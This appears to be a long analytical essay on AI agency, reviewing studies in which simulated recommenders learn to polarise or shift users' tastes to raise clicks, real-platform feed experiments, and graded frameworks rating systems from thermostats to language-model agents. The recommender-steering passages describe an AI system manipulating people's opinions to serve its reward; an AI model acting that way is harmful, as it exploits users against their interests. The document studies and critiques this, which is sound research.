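Kasirzadeh and Evans explain the incentive with a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing can affect another. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the pictures. The recommender has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs a variable, $\theta$, for the opinions and interests that the recommender can't observe. What people read can change their opinions, so an arrow also runs from each recommendation to the user's later opinions. This gives the path

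$$A_x\rightarrow\theta_{x+1}\rightarrow S_{x+2}\rightarrow R_{x+1},$$

where $A_x$ is the recommendation at step $x$, $S$ is the record of the user's behaviour and $R$ is the reward.

The designers intend the recommender to earn its reward through a shorter path, $A_x\rightarrow S_{x+1}\rightarrow R_x$, by showing people things they already want to click on. The path through $\theta$ lets it earn more by changing the user. This doesn't require tampering with the reward, which still comes from real clicks.

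The diagram shows that recommendations could affect reward through opinions, but not that changing opinions would increase the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore call user tampering "learnable" only if the recommender can affect opinions in a way that raises its expected reward. They say that a recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. This is close to the causal test by Kenton and colleagues, with the training process included in the system.

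### Can a learning system find the incentive?

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Each click earns the recommender one point. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. When partisan users see an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. This rule is loosely based on research into polarisation on social media.

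The recommender was trained by Q-learning, the method that many of the simulated trading programs used, on five users with different politics. For left-wing users, it learned to test their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles, then show them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and spend the second half showing them left-wing articles. For right-wing users, it did the reverse. The rule did not apply to the centrist user, whose existing tastes the recommender simply matched. It used the same strategies with partisan users it had not been trained on.

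A rough calculation shows why the system can get more clicks by first showing the strong-left user right-wing articles. Suppose each right-wing article multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by 1.1. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. If the system started with seven right-wing articles instead, those would get only 0.7 clicks, but they would raise the chance to its 75% maximum. The remaining 23 left-wing articles would then get about 17 clicks, for a total of nearly 18.

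The detour would reduce total clicks if the recommender showed only eight articles. Starting with a right-wing one would lose 0.3 of a click and gain 0.04 of a click on each of the seven left, or 0.28 in total. Whether a recommender takes such a detour therefore depends heavily on how far ahead it counts its rewards.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with random recommendations and with a simple bandit-like policy, which recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck to whichever source had the best click rate so far. The bandit-like policy performed about as well as the learned one. They consider this an extra reason for concern, because the learner kept settling on deliberate polarisation when a cruder method would have done nearly as well. But the bandit-like policy also polarises people by accident, since about a third of its first ten articles come from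 the side that a partisan user opposes. So the comparison doesn't show how well a recommender could perform while leaving opinions alone.

They chose simple Q-learning because, with enough training, it is guaranteed to find the best policy. Their result therefore shows that polarising people is the best policy in this small world. The neural networks on a real platform, with millions of items to choose from, might not find such a policy.

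### An incentive that short-sighted training fails to hide

Making a recommender count only its immediate reward seems like an easy way to hide the incentive. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a learner gains half a point by "defecting" but loses a full point at the next step. A learner that counts only its immediate reward should always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

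They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the learners often cooperated. None of them counted future rewards, but those that happened to cooperate tended to score better and so to be copied. A short-sighted Q-learning program sometimes cooperated even without this selection, and in three of five runs it did so 80–90% of the time. This happened because it usually repeated its last action, so cooperating tended to coincide with the benefits of having cooperated before.

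The next experiment used a simulated news site, where a small neural network predicted which type of article each user would click on. Users became more interested in whatever the site put at the top, and those who liked what they saw came back more often. Across 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. When Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders of equal accuracy, population-based training produced more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below.

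They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which keeps moving each learner to a different copy of the environment so that other learners benefit from the changes it makes. This worked well in the simple game but not on the simulated news site.

A company does something similar to population-based training when it tries several versions of a recommender on different groups of users and keeps the one with the most engagement after a month. If one version makes its users easier to please, the company may select it for that reason without knowing it. This could happen even if every version only predicts clicks.

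### Estimating the change before launch

Russell later co-wrote *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), a study of how a company might detect such changes in advance. The researchers simulated users whose tastes were directions on a circle, all starting near 130 degrees. Users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting other users' tastes toward those directions. The researchers trained a model on 7,500 histories of ten choices each and used it to predict how users' tastes would change under a recommender not yet in use.

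To judge a recommender, they asked how much people would value the items they chose according to three sets of tastes. These were the tastes they had at the time, the tastes they started with, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The penalised version of the recommender was trained to maximise

$$E\big[\hat r(u_t)+\nu_1\,\hat r(u_0)+\nu_2\,\hat r(u_t^{\text{random}})\big],$$

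where the terms are the values by current, initial and random-feed tastes, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are weights. In the experiments all three terms counted equally.

| Recommender | Value by current tastes (engagement) | Value by initial tastes | Value by random-feed tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
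| Reinforcement learning with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning got the most engagement, but only by giving people things that they would not have valued with their original tastes. The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced engagement by almost 30%, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight. That left the penalised recommender with less engagement than the short-sighted one. The penalised recommender's high total is to be expected, since it was trained to maximise that total.

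More encouragingly, the method worked without direct access to the simulated users' tastes. A penalised recommender trained only on the learned model scored 15.52 when the researchers tested it on the simulated users. The model overestimated the unpenalised version's score, at 7.17 instead of the true 3.36, but it ranked the two correctly. However, the penalty inherently counts against welcome changes too. If good recommendations led someone to discover a love of cooking, that would count as a departure from both their initial tastes and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

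The short-sighted recommender also moved people's tastes in the same direction, though less strongly. Its objective gave no credit for later engagement, so the change was a side effect of showing people what they would respond to at the time. Someone who saw only the change in tastes could not tell this side effect from weaker steering.

### Do the simulations find only what their makers put in?

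The most serious objection to these studies is that the researchers built in the human responses that make steering possible. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule by hand. Krueger and colleagues say that the shift in their users happens "by construction", and Carroll and colleagues chose a setup in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive. Real people may respond differently. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites surveys in which users reported choosing what to consume strategically, and psychological models in which opinions drift back to a baseline after a temporary change.

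The size of the response matters as well as its direction. If each right-wing article made the strong-left user only 1% more likely to click on left-wing ones, the detour would lose clicks even over 30 articles, and Q-learning would not adopt it. The same simulation can also support opposite conclusions, depending on which comparison its makers choose. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations based on real shopping and music data. Users who relied more on recommendations seemed to consume a wider variety of items when compared at the end of a simulation, but variety fell with every recommender tested when users were followed over time with that reliance held fixed.

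One can reply that the researchers built in how users respond, but not how the recommender acts on those responses. Nobody programmed the recommender to use the three-phase strategy, reverse it for right-wing users or drop it for the centrist. Krueger and colleagues' users also changed under both kinds of training, so the training caused the difference between the two.

This reply is enough to defend the conditional claim that, if people respond in a certain way, a learner can find the incentive and use the response. It is not evidence that people do respond that way, or that a recommender with real users has discovered that they do.

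### Evidence from real platforms

YouTube's reinforcement-learning recommender optimized for outcomes only hours ahead, so it had no direct incentive to spend months changing someone's tastes. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that it might still have had an incentive to draw people into a long series for an evening. Rawat notes that the system retrained continuously on data less than a day old, and that its developers did not report any explicit safeguards for safety, quality or diversity.

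Some experiments test how easily recommendations influence people, but not whether a recommender is trying to influence them. In a laboratory study, *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), people received a system's prediction of whether they would like each piece of music before it played. The system predicted "like" and "dislike" equally often, and people's ratings moved toward its predictions, particularly when they trusted it. The system gained nothing from the ratings, so it influenced people without steering them.

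*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. The researchers altered YouTube recommendations to create "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes", and found limited effects on political opinions. This is good evidence that an hour of slanted recommendations does not transform people's politics. But participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and the researchers chose the slant. The experiments could not detect slow changes in opinion, or show what a learning algorithm would do if such changes helped it meet its objective.

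Audits with automated accounts have the opposite weakness. They can run for weeks on a real platform, but the accounts have no opinions to change. In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), accounts logged in twice a day for three weeks around the 2022 US midterm elections and collected the first 50 tweets from both the algorithmic and the chronological feed. Comparing the two feeds can show what the algorithm adds. In an earlier audit, *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, accounts that began by following right-leaning sources stayed on the conservative side, while those that began with left-leaning sources tended to drift toward the centre. These accounts had no $\theta$ for the recommender to alter, so the drift came from their surroundings and their fixed rules.

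An audit can also show what a recommender does when people's choices no longer guide it. The journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2024) reports in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* that Manoel Ribeiro, who co-wrote a 2024 study of YouTube, said someone who followed YouTube's recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they typically do. This is evidence against a general push toward extremes, but a system that steered each person differently might show no general push.

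### Switching the algorithm on and off

Randomised experiments on people's own feeds address the question more directly. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. Those users spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a related experiment, in which showing people less from politically like-minded sources had no detectable effect on polarisation.

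Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a possible reason for such results. In 2023 they paid users of X, formerly Twitter, to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, but switching it on moved users' views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they became 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their party allegiance and their hostility to the other party did not change.

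The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following such accounts after switching it off, so its effects persisted. Gauthier and colleagues caution that people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

This is good evidence for the arrow from recommendations to opinions in Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram. It is not evidence that the algorithm changed opinions in order to increase engagement. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, against 2,781 in the chronological feed, so a ranker that only favoured popular posts could have had the same effect. The platform's owner might also have wanted a conservative slant, in which case a person steered the users. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test whether the change in opinions increased later engagement,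 and whether the ranking depended on that increase.

Feed experiments may also miss effects on society as a whole. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that a chronological feed still contains posts that other people found through the algorithm and shared. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* adds that algorithms may change what people choose to post. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found that a chronological feed consistently made political debate less segregated, although Gauthier and colleagues had found no effect on individuals' polarisation. The algorithm could cause all of these effects whether or not it was pursuing them.

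### The bedtime videos that kept people awake

The clearest field evidence about the learning loop comes from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), which studies a campaign to reduce late-night use of a Chinese video platform with over 400 million daily users. In the campaign, 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one. During the campaign, this group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks later, its late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

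Luo and colleagues think the videos revealed that people wanted more celebrity-related content than the recommender had been showing them, and that the recommender then adjusted to the new data. Afterwards, people's feeds contained more from categories that celebrity fans tended to watch, such as games and anime. Live-stream viewing, which the video recommender did not control, stayed the same.

The experiment's evidence that use rose is much stronger than its evidence for why it rose. The researchers inferred the recommender's adjustment from the contents of people's feeds. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% in share after the campaign, against 3.9% for games, which is odd if the system had discovered an interest in celebrities. People who stay up later may also see a different mix of videos for other reasons. Luo and colleagues cannot rule out that the celebrities made people fonder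 of the platform.

If this account is right, a temporary change in what people saw produced new data, and the recommender adapted its policy in a way that increased engagement, against the campaign's purpose. On this account, it did so by discovering tastes that people already had. That supports treating the retraining loop as something that pursues engagement, but it does not support the claim that the loop changes people's tastes to increase engagement.

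### When influence would be evidence of agency

None of these field studies made the comparison required by Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting. A company could approximate it by training two versions of its recommender, one rewarded for actual clicks and the other for the clicks predicted from each user's original tastes. The second version would gain no reward from changing people's tastes. If the first version showed people things that led to more clicks only after their tastes had changed, and the second did not, that would be strong evidence of steering. The test would become less reliable over time, because people also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that companies seldom permit research that might damage their reputations, so outsiders could rarely run the test.

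Steering in this sense can be harmless. A music service might learn to space out a favourite song so that the listener does not tire of it. This meets the definition, because the service would have learned a different policy if repetition had no effect on taste, yet most listeners would welcome it. The test can show that a system uses its effects on people as a means, but whether it manipulates them also depends on harm and consent.

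Influence on users, however large, is therefore weak evidence of agency. A policy that depends on that influence advancing the system's objective is much better evidence, and simulated recommenders have learned such policies. Even then, the training process would have adapted, not the finished policy. Finding no steering would not settle whether recommenders are agents either, because a system can pursue clicks without changing people's tastes.

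## What do graded scales of agency say about the older systems?

The older systems usually have some of feedback, discretion and adaptation, but not all three. A PID controller has feedback but no discretion, while a recommender may have some discretion but adapt only when its company retrains it. Because of mixed results like these, many researchers treat agency as a matter of degree. Some refuse to draw any line between agents and other systems, while others set a minimum and grade the systems above it.

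### Four characteristics and no line

Several later frameworks, including Bent's, build on a list by Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. Because different disciplines mean such different things by agency, the paper does not define it as something a system either has or lacks. It names four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

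- **Underspecification** is how far the system can achieve a goal that people give it when nobody has spelled out how.
- **Directness of impact** is how far its actions affect the world without a person mediating or intervening.
- **Goal-directedness** is how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- **Long-term planning** is how far its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, or to predict far ahead.

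Their example is compiling a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, opens and reads the papers, checks the bibliographies and writes the review. A more agentic system needs only the topic and searches the literature by itself, as WebGPT, a language model that could browse the web, did to some extent. The person saves work but loses some control, because the system selects which papers are relevant.

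The example shows why a gradual account is attractive. Between the search engine and WebGPT, one can imagine a search engine that suggests related papers, one that also summarises them, and one that also drafts a paragraph from the summaries. None of these additions looks like the point where agency begins. But a distinction can be useful without a sharp boundary, as the one between day and night is. The lack of a sharp boundary also doesn't mean that everything on the scale has at least a little agency.

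Chan and colleagues seem to accept this last point when they discuss factory robots. They write that many are highly autonomous, meaning that they run for long periods without an operator, but "do not have agency". Their reason is that the robots stay within the factory and affect only what they are supposed to, such as the product. The verdict is plausible, since a factory robot usually has no more discretion than a washing machine. But it is hard to reconcile with an account that draws no line between agents and non-agents, because a robot that acts directly on car bodies should score above zero. Their reason is also not one of their four characteristics.

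Underspecification is close to discretion, and directness of impact is close to autonomy, as Chan and colleagues note. Their list has no entry for feedback or adaptation. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, has a related scale that adds adaptability and the complexity of the environment. It defines adaptability as coping with novel or unexpected circumstances, which is easier for a system than changing its policy. The Remote Agent would get credit for adaptability because it planned around a stuck camera switch, although its model of the switch stayed the same.

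### Profiles with levels

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. They adapted the levels of autonomy from the car industry's scale for self-driving. Three of the dimensions run as follows:

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | No goal | No task in any domain |
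| 1 | Automates one task; a person directly oversees the others | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One specific task |
| 2 | Automates several tasks; a person must be ready to take over | One goal that needs a more complex series of actions | A group of closely related tasks |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone, but needs a person's input on critical matters | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several domains that need different cognitive abilities |
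| 4 | Does every task alone in certain circumstances; a person oversees the rest | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them hard | Most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does every task without oversight or control | Can also generate its own goals without limit and interpret vague ones | Every human cognitive task |

The remaining dimension, efficacy, is the power to affect an environment. A system that can only observe gets 0. For any other system, the level works out as the sum of two numbers. The first is 1 for constrained impact, 2 for intermediate impact and 3 for comprehensive impact. The second is 0 if the environment is simulated, 1 if the system reaches the outside world only through people, and 2 if it acts on physical things.

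Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate four systems, including ChatGPT-3.5 as a plain chatbot without tools.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3: plays unsupervised, but people start and end games and fix technical problems | 1: affects only a simulated game | 2: one goal, reached by a complex series of moves | 1: only go |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2: writes its own answers, but people start each task and check the results | 2: affects the world only through its readers | 3: handles complicated requests, but can't break down the hardest ones | 3: many kinds of language task |
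| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3: carries out long series of actions without direct supervision | 3: works mostly through people, but can also operate software | 4: coordinates several objectives | 3: language, analysis and computer use |
| Waymo's car | 4: drives itself, but may ask for human help in unusual cases | 4: acts on the physical world, often irreversibly | 4: balances safety, speed and comfort | 2: the tasks involved in driving |

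The car ranks above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on autonomy and efficacy, equals it on goal complexity, and ranks below it only on generality. AlphaGo, which only played go, ranks above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy. These ratings show that a system can be far more general than an older one without exceeding it in every respect. They don't show how a car compares with the best language-model agents of late 2026, because both language models are now old, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that new tools or a new use can change a system's profile considerably.

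Some of the levels give odd results for simpler software. The Slammer worm did everything it was capable of without oversight, so it has level 5 autonomy, although it had no choices to make. A thermostat has a constrained impact on a physical room, so its efficacy is level 3, the same as Claude's. The environment categories don't fit trading programs and worms well, because these programs act on markets and computers without a person in between but handle no physical objects.

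The scale's purpose explains much of this. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want to help regulators match oversight to risk, and they describe the efficacy levels as heuristics. A regulator has good reason to worry about a worm that nobody can stop, even if it is simple. Goal complexity is a better guide than autonomy or efficacy to how much a system works out for itself.

### A minimum before the scale

Bent combines a cutoff with a scale of "agenticness", a term chosen to avoid the philosophical associations of "agency". To pass the cutoff, a system must have a lasting impact, pursue goals in a planned way and keep a memory of its surroundings. Bent then rates the systems that pass as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (keeping track of its situation over time), learning and adaptation, and autonomy.

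A robot vacuum cleaner passes Bent's test for agency. Bent puts it at the threshold level for environmental interaction, because it senses and avoids obstacles but can't manipulate them. It is also at the threshold for goal-directed behaviour, because it has one objective and simple strategies such as returning to its charger. Its autonomy is intermediate, and so is its temporal coherence, since it stores a map and a cleaning history. Learning is its weakest dimension because it doesn't improve with experience. A language-model assistant that manages a calendar and books travel gets the same ratings for temporal coherence and autonomy, and higher ratings for the other three dimensions.

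Bent excludes simple chatbots, basic classifiers and static expert systems, which apply a fixed set of expert rules to questions. An expert system that only gives advice does not change its surroundings, whereas the vacuum cleaner does. This is a better reason to exclude expert systems than the fact that they don't learn, because learning is not among the three requirements and the vacuum cleaner doesn't learn either. But it would not apply to an expert system connected to a set of valves, and the case for excluding that system would depend on whether it planned. Bent treats recommenders and language models with tools as boundary cases whose status depends on their design.

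A follow-up by Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, keeps the five dimensions and collects ways to measure them. One measure of navigation scores a failed attempt as 0 and a successful one as the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, then averages the scores over all attempts. In Orseau and colleagues' grid world, the triangle that took 66 steps could have made the trip in 36. It would score 36/66, or 0.55, while a direct route would score 1. Yet the long route was much stronger evidence that the triangle had a goal than a direct one would have been. The measure is useful for comparing how well agents navigate, but a more skilful system is not necessarily more of an agent.

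*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* sets a different minimum. An agent must have lasting intentions, perceive its situation, appraise what is significant, choose its behaviour under constraints, and revise that behaviour in light of the results. Each element can be absent, partial or full, and an agent needs all five at least in part. The appraisal must draw on something beyond the current input, such as a memory or a prediction, and must weigh how much the situation matters instead of checking it against a fixed rule. A thermostat does not meet this requirement, so it does not count as an agent.

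An agent or system is delegated if someone has given it a mandate, meaning a task that they authorised and can withdraw, and autonomous if nobody has. A thermostat's set point is a minimal mandate, so the thermostat is a "delegated system" and not a delegated agent, as is a scheduled automation rule. A program that learns a game by playing against itself is an autonomous agent because nobody holds a mandate over it. A driverless car whose owner sets the destination and can override the trip is a delegated agent, even if it needs little help with the driving.

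The same paper reports how fully each system realises nine elements of agency, including the five required ones. The thermostat and the automation rule both score 22%, a chatbot without memory 33%, a chat assistant with memory and tools 39%, and a coding agent 56%. The chat assistant scores only half a mark more than the chatbot, for partial appraisal, but it is classed as a delegated agent and the chatbot as a delegated system. Setting a minimum can therefore let a small and debatable difference in score decide whether a system counts as an agent, and the paper recommends flagging such close calls.

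The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) summarises a much lower minimum set by Bommarito and colleagues, in which a goal, perception and action are enough for "minimal agency". To be agentic, a system also needs further properties, including a repeated cycle of perceiving and acting and a defined stopping condition. A thermostat meets the minimum but has no stopping condition, because it is meant to run indefinitely, whereas an office bot that stops when its queue is empty has one.

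### Eight systems on one scale

Chan and colleagues did not rate valve controllers, office bots or worms. The ratings below are new judgements based on their four definitions, from 0 (practically none) to 3 (high). The worm is the Morris worm, and the order-splitting program is the one that sold E-mini contracts in 2010. The price setter is the Q-learning program from Calvano and colleagues' experiments, rated as if a firm had let it set real prices. The language-model agent uses software tools and asks for approval before important steps.

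| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback controller (PID) | 0: a formula fixes every output | 3: moves the valve itself | 3: drives a measurable error toward zero | 0: responds to past and present errors only |
| Scripted RPA bot, unattended | 0: a developer wrote every step | 3: enters invoices without approval | 1: completes set steps and tracks no quantity | 1: later steps depend on earlier ones, in a fixed order |
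| Worm | 1: four ways into a machine, all supplied by its author | 3: copies itself without help | 2: acts as if to spread, but its rule for repeat infections crashed its hosts | 0: no plan beyond the next machine |
| Order-splitting program | 1: sets the size and timing of orders by a fixed rule | 3: sends orders straight to the market | 2: keeps to a share of trading volume, but ignores the price | 1: keeps selling until the order is complete, but forecasts nothing |
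| Q-learning price setter | 2: finds its own strategy, but only among 15 prices | 3: sets prices without approval | 3: learns to increase profit | 2: training counts later profits, but the program looks up each price in a table |
| Retrained recommender | 2: picks items for each user, but can only select and order them | 2: controls the screen, but further effects depend on the user | 3: ranks items by a numerical score | 1: usually looks no further than the current visit |
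| Driverless car | 3: needs only a destination | 3: drives itself | 2: balances aims that don't reduce to one agreed quantity | 2: each manoeuvre prepares for the next, over one trip |
| Language-model agent | 3: needs only a task in ordinary language | 2: uses tools, but people approve important steps | 2: pursues the task, which often has no numerical measure | 3: builds on earlier steps throughout a long task |

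The older systems differ little in directness of impact, because most of them ran without anyone approving each action. Systems with simple objectives score higher on goal-directedness. The valve controller scores higher than the car because its objective depends on one number, the temperature error, while a good taxi ride depends on several things.

A recommender with fixed parameters would get the same ratings as one that is retrained, although retraining gives the system its best chance of passing Kenton and colleagues' causal test. A retrained recommender would probably rate somewhat higher on Shavit and colleagues' adaptability dimension. Their environmental complexity dimension would also separate the car from the price setter, whose environment had 225 states.

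### Where raters could disagree

The valve controller gets 3 for goal-directedness because Chan and colleagues ask only whether a system acts *as if* someone had designed it to achieve a quantifiable objective, and it plainly does. A strict rater might give it 0 or 1. Bent requires goals that adapt to the environment, and a set point doesn't adapt.

The price setter's rating for planning depends on whether the rater considers its training or the finished program. Chan and colleagues' definition refers to what a system is "designed/trained" to do, which would justify a 3. A rater who takes planning to mean comparing possible futures before acting would give a 0, because the trained program only looks up entries in a table.

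The recommender is harder still to rate. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook uses eight dimensions to rate one that learns by reinforcement learning to increase watch time. It scores high on goal-directedness and on how well its parts work together, fairly well on learning, and moderate to high on flexibility. Autonomy and coherence over time are low to moderate, and embodiment and the ability to reflect on its own goals are very low. By autonomy Crook means starting actions without a prompt, and a recommender waits until someone opens the app, even though it then serves millions of people without supervision. Chan and colleagues' directness of impact instead concerns whether a person stands between the system and its effects. A rater who thought of the company's staff would give the recommender 3 because none of them approves its choices, while one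 who thought of its users might give it 1.

Crook argues that a system's pattern of ratings across the dimensions of agency matters more than any total. People recognise agents by signs such as a body and movement that seems to start by itself. A recommender has neither, so people may not notice that it pursues a goal effectively, possibly against their interests. This is a good reason to keep the dimensions separate, even though Crook's ratings are rough estimates.

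Scores also depend heavily on which example the rater picks. Slammer would score 0 for underspecification, while the Morris worm scores 1. The computer-use tool that Průcha and colleagues tested ran on a language model, but it would score about 1 once they had told it which buttons to click.

People can also disagree about which dimensions to include. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* includes acting for reasons, on which a valve controller would presumably score zero. *Agency from a causal perspective* also considers self-preservation, and notes that recommenders and GPS navigation are somewhat goal-directed but show no drive to preserve themselves.

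### Why there is no single ranking

With equal weights, the totals are 5 for the RPA bot, 6 for the valve controller and the worm, 7 for the order-splitting program, 8 for the recommender, and 10 for the price setter, the car and the language-model agent. If directness counts double, the price setter and the car each score 13 and the language-model agent scores 12. If planning counts double, the language-model agent scores 13 and the other two score 12. Chan and colleagues give no weights, and nothing in the four definitions favours one set over another. Adding the ratings also assumes that a step from 0 to 1 matters as much as a step from 2 to 3.

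One system ranks above another under any positive weights if it scores at least as high on every characteristic and higher on at least one. By this rule the car ranks above the RPA bot, the worm and the order-splitting program, but the rule settles only 10 of the 28 possible pairs. The language-model agent does not rank above any of the other seven by this rule, because it scores lower than six of them on directness and lower than the recommender on goal-directedness. If its user switched off the requests for approval, its directness would rise to 3, and it would rank above the car, the worm, the order-splitting program and the RPA bot under any positive weights, even though the model had not changed.

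Adding may also be the wrong way to combine the ratings. Chan and colleagues stress that the characteristics matter "particularly in combination", which could mean that each one counts for little without the others. Multiplying the ratings would reflect this. The valve controller, the RPA bot and the worm would then get 0, the order-splitting program 6 and the recommender 12, while the top three would still tie, at 36 each. Multiplication would also explain the verdict on factory robots, because a robot that follows a fixed routine has no underspecification and would get 0 however directly it acted. Chan and colleagues don't propose this formula, though, and using it would implicitly set a minimum for each characteristic.

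### How a minimum changes the result

Bent's three requirements would exclude most of the eight systems before anyone rated them. The valve controller and the order-splitting program have fixed targets and don't plan. The RPA bot and the worm follow methods that people wrote in advance. The price setter has a fixed reward and doesn't plan once it is trained. By Bent's account, many recommenders fall short too. The car probably passes, as does the language-model agent if its tools let it make lasting changes and it keeps track of its situation.

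This minimum can reverse the order that the ratings suggest. A robot vacuum cleaner might get 2 for underspecification, 3 for directness, 2 for goal-directedness and 1 for planning, a total of 8. Bent would count it as an agent because it has a map and a simple strategy, but would not count the price setter, which has a total of 10. A reader who saw only Bent's verdicts might wrongly assume that the vacuum cleaner had more of everything that matters.

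*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* would probably treat the price setter differently. It counts a program that learns a game by playing against itself as an agent, and the price setter learns in much the same way. The price setter would be a delegated agent, because a firm gives it a task and can withdraw that task. Both minimums exclude the valve controller, the scripted bot and the order-splitting program, but all three would meet Bommarito and colleagues' minimum of a goal, perception and action.

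## Do language-model agents differ in kind from older software?

A graded scale can rate a language-model agent above a valve controller without showing whether they differ in kind. Foster's contrast between a process that executes a program and an agent that pursues a goal implies that they do. That is right only if there is a property that every language-model agent has and no older system has, and that property explains something important about the new systems.

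The last condition rules out trivial answers. Every language-model agent contains a language model and the Remote Agent did not, but this is only a difference in parts unless we can say what the language model makes possible. The philosophical article *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) calls the property that defines a kind "super-explanatory".

A proposed difference in kind fails if even one older system has the feature said to be new. Language-model agents that lack the feature need more careful treatment, because a company can restrict an agent until it does very little, as with the invoice bot that can only choose between "enter it" and "send it to a clerk". Such restrictions don't remove the model's underlying abilities, so it seems fair to judge an agent by what the same model could do with fewer of them.

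### Goals in ordinary language

Anyone who can describe a task can give it to a language-model agent. The description can be vague, include exceptions and change halfway through, and nobody has to translate it into code. This explains a good deal about who uses these systems and for what. Every language-model agent accepts tasks in ordinary language, but only because that is part of the definition.

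The ability to accept goals in English and work out how to achieve them does not by itself set language-model agents apart from older software. The best counterexample is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970. It took typed English commands about coloured blocks on a simulated table. When told to pick up a block with another on top, it worked out that it had to move the upper one first. It could also work out what "it" referred to and ask which block the user meant. However, SHRDLU had no information about anything beyond its table, and nobody managed to extend the method to ordinary life.

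### Actions nobody listed

Most older programs choose from a list of options. The price setter had 15 prices, and Pinterest's bandit had 49 pairs of weights. A language-model agent that can write and run code can create a new program, use it once and discard it.

The Remote Agent composed plans that nobody had listed, but it built them from activities its programmers had described, such as turning the spacecraft or running the engine. The language-model agent also combines existing parts in new ways, since its programs consist of commands from an existing programming language. Whether it alone invents its basic actions depends on whether the programs or the commands count as basic.

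Genetic programming is a closer match, because its output is code. The method, which John Koza and others developed from the late 1980s, generates many small programs at random, scores them on a task, and recombines pieces of the best ones over many generations. Some of these programs work in ways their makers did not expect. But the makers had to supply a numerical score for every task, and a request such as "find out why the customer is unhappy" doesn't come with one. Older systems could therefore compose new actions, but only for tasks that people had carefully prepared.

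### Work in many domains

The same language model can read an invoice, repair a program and plan a children's party. None of the older systems can do such a wide range of tasks. DeepMind's 2015 Atari player used one learning method for dozens of video games, but Butlin (2022) points out in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that its makers trained it separately on each game, and that it lost the ability to play one game when they trained it on another.

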